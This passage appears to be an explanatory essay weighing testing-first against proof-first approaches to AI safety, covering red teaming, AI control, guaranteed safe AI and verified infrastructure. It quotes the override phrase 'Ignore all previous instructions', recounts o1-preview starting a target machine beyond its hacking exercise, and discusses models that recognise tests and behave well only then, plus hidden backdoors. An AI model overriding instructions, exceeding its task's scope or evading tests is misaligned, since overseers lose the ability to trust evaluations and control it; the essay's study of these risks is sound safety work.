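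They trace many such failures to the design of chatbots. The developer's instructions and the user's message reach the model as one piece of text, so the model may treat part of the user's message as an instruction from the developer. For 22 months, users could get past the developer's instructions to OpenAI's best models with the words "Ignore all previous instructions". They compare this weakness to memory errors in C programs, which decades of defences failed to stop but languages such as Rust prevent by design.

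Williams-King and colleagues expect attackers to keep winning until developers adopt more principled designs, because finding a new attack on a chatbot takes far fewer resources than building a defence. They call formal methods essential where a failure would be catastrophic. Their example is NASA, which spent about $30 million a year on a program of 400,000 lines and reduced its bugs to 0.01 per thousand lines, compared with 15 to 50 in ordinary professional software. At those rates, the program would have had about four bugs instead of 6,000 to 20,000. But they don't report that NASA proved the program correct, so the example mainly shows what spending $75 a line every year can achieve.

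### What a tester has to know

The case for testing first has a more modest aim, which is to make a system safer than it was:

1. To recognise a failure, testers need to know only what counts as one.
2. People can define some serious failures without knowing how to build an AI system with good motives. If a model copies itself to an outside computer without permission, the safeguards have failed, whatever its motive.
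3. A red team that tries as hard as it can to cause such a failure provides evidence about bad cases as well as typical ones.
4. Developers can repair what the red team finds before anyone exploits it.

AI control is one example of this approach. Researchers in this field design and test safeguards that should prevent serious harm even if a model is trying to cause it.

Someone can accept all four premises and still doubt that the repaired system is safe. Advocates of theory first ask what would justify trusting a very powerful AI system, while advocates of testing first ask whether attacking present systems is useful. The two camps come into real conflict when a company treats a test that finds no flaws as sufficient reason to release a much more powerful model, or when a critic dismisses testing because it cannot give a guarantee. Yudkowsky calls adversarial reasoning "mandatory" and does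 not dismiss testing.

### Is machine learning like security?

Pope (2023), in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, doubted that experience in computer security is a good guide to AI, because machine learning tolerates changes that would break a secure system. Researchers can swap neighbouring layers of a language model with little loss of performance, whereas swapping two steps of a cryptographic protocol usually ruins it. Researchers can also train copies of a model on different tasks, add up the resulting changes to their weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and get one model that does several of the tasks well.

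These examples show that models cope well with changes that aren't meant to do harm. But in the example of the image classifier that adds up 3,072 numbers, an attacker who chooses the direction of every small change can move the total by about 3. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and typically move it by only about 0.06.

Pope also argued that training does not involve an enemy. A security measure that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt to it. But the procedure that adjusts a model's weights does not adapt to defeat the developers. If a training method gives a model good values 99% of the time, it should continue to do so, and Pope considered such a method "very close to a full alignment solution". He made an exception for released models, because some users try to make them misbehave, but pointed out that ChatGPT does not try to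 jailbreak itself.

How reassuring 99% is depends on how often developers use the method and how much harm one bad model can do. The chance of a bad model is 1% if they use it once, but if they use it 100 times and the results are independent, the chance of at least one is 63%.

Critics replied that the adversary to worry about is the model that training produces. Training searches for a model that scores well, and one that scores well for the wrong reasons might later work against its developers. Pope agreed that the security mindset would be appropriate for a model whose goals already conflicted with its developers'. He thought that avoiding such a model was a different problem, on which researchers had made enormous progress. His critics thought that most ways of training a powerful AI system would produce bad goals, so developers would need the security mindset to choose a training method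 that didn't.

An incident at OpenAI gives each side some support. The company gave its o1-preview model a hacking exercise, but the target computer failed to start. According to Williams-King and colleagues, the model searched the test network, found the service that managed the target and started the target itself. No user had tried to trick the model into going outside the exercise, so misbehaviour can occur without a hostile user. But the model was pursuing the goal OpenAI had given it, and nothing in the account suggests it was plotting against the company.

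Others object that security specialists have an incentive to exaggerate, because people remember an expert who dismissed an attack that later happened for longer than one who warned of an attack that never did. This is a good reason to ask for a demonstration of an attack, which testers can provide.

### Can anyone repair the damage?

Software companies could learn from attacks because most break-ins did limited damage. elspood cites the retailer TJX, which suffered one of the largest data thefts in history and paid millions of dollars in fines, but whose share price soon recovered. Yudkowsky accepts in the drone dialogue that fixing bugs as they appear is sensible for software whose failures destroy nothing important.

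Computer security also has irreversible failures. The Air Force could not take back a secret once a spy had read it, which helps explain why the military wanted proof when universities were content with less. And developers can correct many failures of present AI systems. They therefore have to consider each kind of failure separately, because patching is reasonable for a chatbot that reveals its instructions but not for an AI system that could stop people from patching it.

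### A system that can recognise a test

Most software behaves the same way whether or not somebody is testing it, but some malware does not. Analysts often run suspicious programs on a simulated computer, and the malware may do nothing harmful if it detects the simulation. Williams-King and colleagues warn that an AI model could behave well in tests and badly in real use. The trap door in Multics had a similar effect, because testers without the key saw only normal behaviour.

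*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that test results apply to real use only if the test inputs are similar enough to real ones, and that a deceptive model could exploit any remaining differences. Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that a model would do something seriously harmful in real use, and their test would expose such a model 90% of the time. A clean result lowers the chance to about 1%. But if a harmful model would recognise the test 95% of the time and behave well whenever it did, a clean result lowers the chance only to 9.6%.

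This is a serious objection to tests of what a model is inclined to do. It is weaker when a red team attacks the safeguards directly, because the result then depends on the red team's effort rather than the model's honesty.

### Who can define "safe"?

Memory safety means the same thing for every program, but nobody has a comparable definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that both "harm" and "cause" are hard to define mathematically, although researchers have proposed theories of each. They suggest that developers could use several specifications at once, or assign a probability to each. Williams-King and colleagues describe a related idea from Stuart Russell, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, that an AI system uncertain about what people want has a reason to ask them before doing something that might be harmful.

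The lack of a definition of failure hinders proof more than testing. A proof needs a complete mathematical definition in advance, while a tester can see what an AI system did and then judge it harmful. But testers can do this only if they understand what the system did. If they cannot tell whether a complicated plan is dangerous, they also lack a usable definition of failure.

### An adversary that the developers can retrain

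AI developers can copy a model, repeat a test thousands of times with small changes, study the model's internal workings and retrain it. This gives them a large advantage over the people who defended Multics, since the Air Force could not look inside a foreign spy's head or retrain him. Pope thinks the main lesson is to avoid rewarding a model for bad actions during training. He adds that this is not easy, because developers often use another trained model to assign the rewards and don't know exactly which behaviour it rewards.

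Testers may miss failures even when they have the model in hand. Dalrymple and colleagues cite research on backdoors that are extremely hard to detect without knowing what triggers them, for much the same reason a good cipher is hard to break. Like elspood's filters, retraining can also prevent the particular failures that testers found without removing their cause.

### Attackers who outgrow their testers

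Penetration testers and spies have roughly similar abilities, so a good tester's failure to break in is some evidence that a spy would fail too. But an AI system might become much more capable than the people who tested its safeguards. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) warn that a technique could work on present systems, create a false sense of security, and then fail on more powerful ones. They want researchers to study which techniques will carry over to more powerful systems.

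Ordinary users can also outdo testers. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that ChatGPT underwent months of detailed evaluation, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of release. Testers can now use AI to search more widely, but their results will still go out of date. For example, the signature scheme HAWK survived expert review until an AI model found its weakness. Developers therefore have to repeat their tests as attackers become more capable.

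Williams-King and colleagues think proof has an advantage here, because a theorem remains true however intelligent the AI is. But a more intelligent AI may be better at finding a false assumption behind the theorem. It may also find a bug in the program that checks the proof, like the one that made Lean accept a false proof in July 2026.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of dangerous AI systems to meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants. They think this will require a quantitative guarantee, which testing alone can't provide because it rests on assumptions that are too strong. In their example, a self-driving car covers a million miles without needing help, and one might conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles.

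That conclusion is only probable, because a car that failed once per million miles on average would still have a 37% chance of driving a million miles without a failure. With 95% confidence, one could claim only that the rate was below three failures per million miles. Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that the result might no longer hold if human drivers became more aggressive around such cars.

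The proposed alternative, called guaranteed safe AI, has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks that the system satisfies the specification, assuming the world model is right.

Suppose an AI system controls the heater of a chemical tank that must never get hotter than 50 degrees. According to the world model, one minute of heating raises the temperature by at most 3 degrees, and the tank can warm by another 2 degrees after the heater goes off. When the AI proposes another minute of heating, the verifier approves only if the tank is at 45 degrees or below, because from 45 degrees it could reach at most 45 + 3 + 2 = 50. Nobody has to understand why the AI made the proposal. As with a reference monitor, safety depends on a mechanism that checks every action.

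A guarantee of this kind can take weaker forms. The verifier might prove that the chance of breaking the specification is below a stated bound. If that is too hard, it might produce an estimate that would approach a correct bound with enough computing time.

Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of engineering later reduced the rate to less than 0.4% per decade. The comparison shows how valuable a theory can be, but it does not show that the theory had to come first, because engineers could also study many collapsed bridges.

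### Proofs about a model of the world

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) objects that people can prove things about symbols but not about the physical world. For example, NASA's engineers verified that the Perseverance lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they did not prove that the lander would land safely on Mars. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

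Dickson thought that the most serious dangers from AI were far too complicated to model. To predict whether a new virus would harm people, one might have to simulate a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly said in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, that such a model would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

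A reply to Dickson's essay pointed out that supporters had proposed something narrower, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. This is much easier to specify, but a list of known pathogens, like elspood's lists of known attacks, would not include new ones.

Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She argued that a model can be accurate without being exact. The model of the tank gives an upper limit on the temperature, not an exact prediction. The guarantee holds if the limits are wide enough to include everything that can really happen. The verifier does not need perfect measurements either. If the thermometer could be wrong by one degree, the verifier would approve heating only at readings of 44 or below.

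The limits can still be wrong. If a jammed valve makes the tank warm by 6 degrees in a minute, a minute of heating takes it from 45 degrees to 51. Ammann recommends a monitor that compares real measurements with the model and switches to a more cautious controller if they disagree. If the tank started at 40 degrees, the monitor would detect the problem at 46 and could turn the heater off in time, but if it started at 45, the monitor would detect the problem too late.

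The tank shows that monitoring is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the world model and the monitor checks whether that model is right. One commenter on Ammann's essay thought a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. The commenter's more serious objection was that it is "risible" to claim that anyone could set useful limits for real problems. A model that puts no limits on the temperature is certainly accurate, but the verifier could then never approve any heating. Developers have to narrow the limits to make the AI useful, and narrower limits are more likely to be wrong.

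Another commenter asked how anyone would set the limits for human psychology needed to prove that an AI system would not exploit it. An engineer can measure how fast a tank warms up, but nobody has a comparable measure of how far a conversation can change a person's mind.

Dickson also thought supporters were promising failure rates of zero. Agustín Martínez Suñé replied that the specification can include probabilities. The proposal does allow this, but developers still need a reliable world model to calculate the probabilities.

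Dickson also argued that a customer who has a proof about a machine cannot easily confirm that the proof describes the machine in front of them, and that someone who uses a chatbot over the internet cannot inspect the machine at all. Honeywell's customers were in this position when they received Multics software that Karger and Schell had secretly altered. Dickson concluded that such proofs would require continuous physical inspection.

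He expected AI to help with proofs well before it could help much with models and specifications. Ammann was more hopeful about models. AI agents now write enormous proofs about software, and the project to describe CPython in Lean shows that they can also write accurate mathematical descriptions. But those agents could run the original program thousands of times and compare the results, which nobody can do with a human body or a society.

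### What developers can verify now

Critics and supporters of guaranteed safe AI largely agree that verifying ordinary software is valuable. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to build verified software, but not as a substitute for other AI safety work. A reader who agreed with most of the "risible" comment still thought part of the programme was worthwhile because it would improve software security.

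Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, ranked ways of making AI more secure, drawing on more than 20 specialists from industry, government and elsewhere. Formal verification came ninth for importance, and standards for expert red teaming came second for cost-effectiveness. Some of the authors work for a company that sells red teaming, and another co-founded a company that sells tools for monitoring AI agents. They disclosed these interests, and independent reviewers checked the recommendations for bias.

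Their suggestions for verification concern the computers and software around a model:

- a limit on how much data an AI agent or a computer can send to outside networks;
- barriers between agents that share a machine, with a limit on how much information can pass between them;
- complete records of what happens on a system, which nobody can alter;
- proof that a program rewritten by AI behaves in the same way as the original.

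Suppose a model's weights take up a terabyte, and a network is proven to let no more than a gigabyte a day out of the building. If the hardware worked as described, even a skilled thief would need 1,000 days to send out the uncompressed weights. The proof would not cover an employee who carried out a disk, and many other secrets would fit in a gigabyte. Engineers who built security kernels accepted a similar compromise when they limited the rate of covert channels instead of eliminating them.

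None of these proofs shows that the model has good motives or gives good answers. An agent that is allowed to make payments can still make harmful ones, and a complete record helps only if somebody can recognise them. Gekker and colleagues therefore combine verification with strict permissions for each agent and with tests that treat the agent as a possible attacker. They also advise against relying on one AI agent to approve another's actions, because agents trained on similar data are likely to make the same mistakes.
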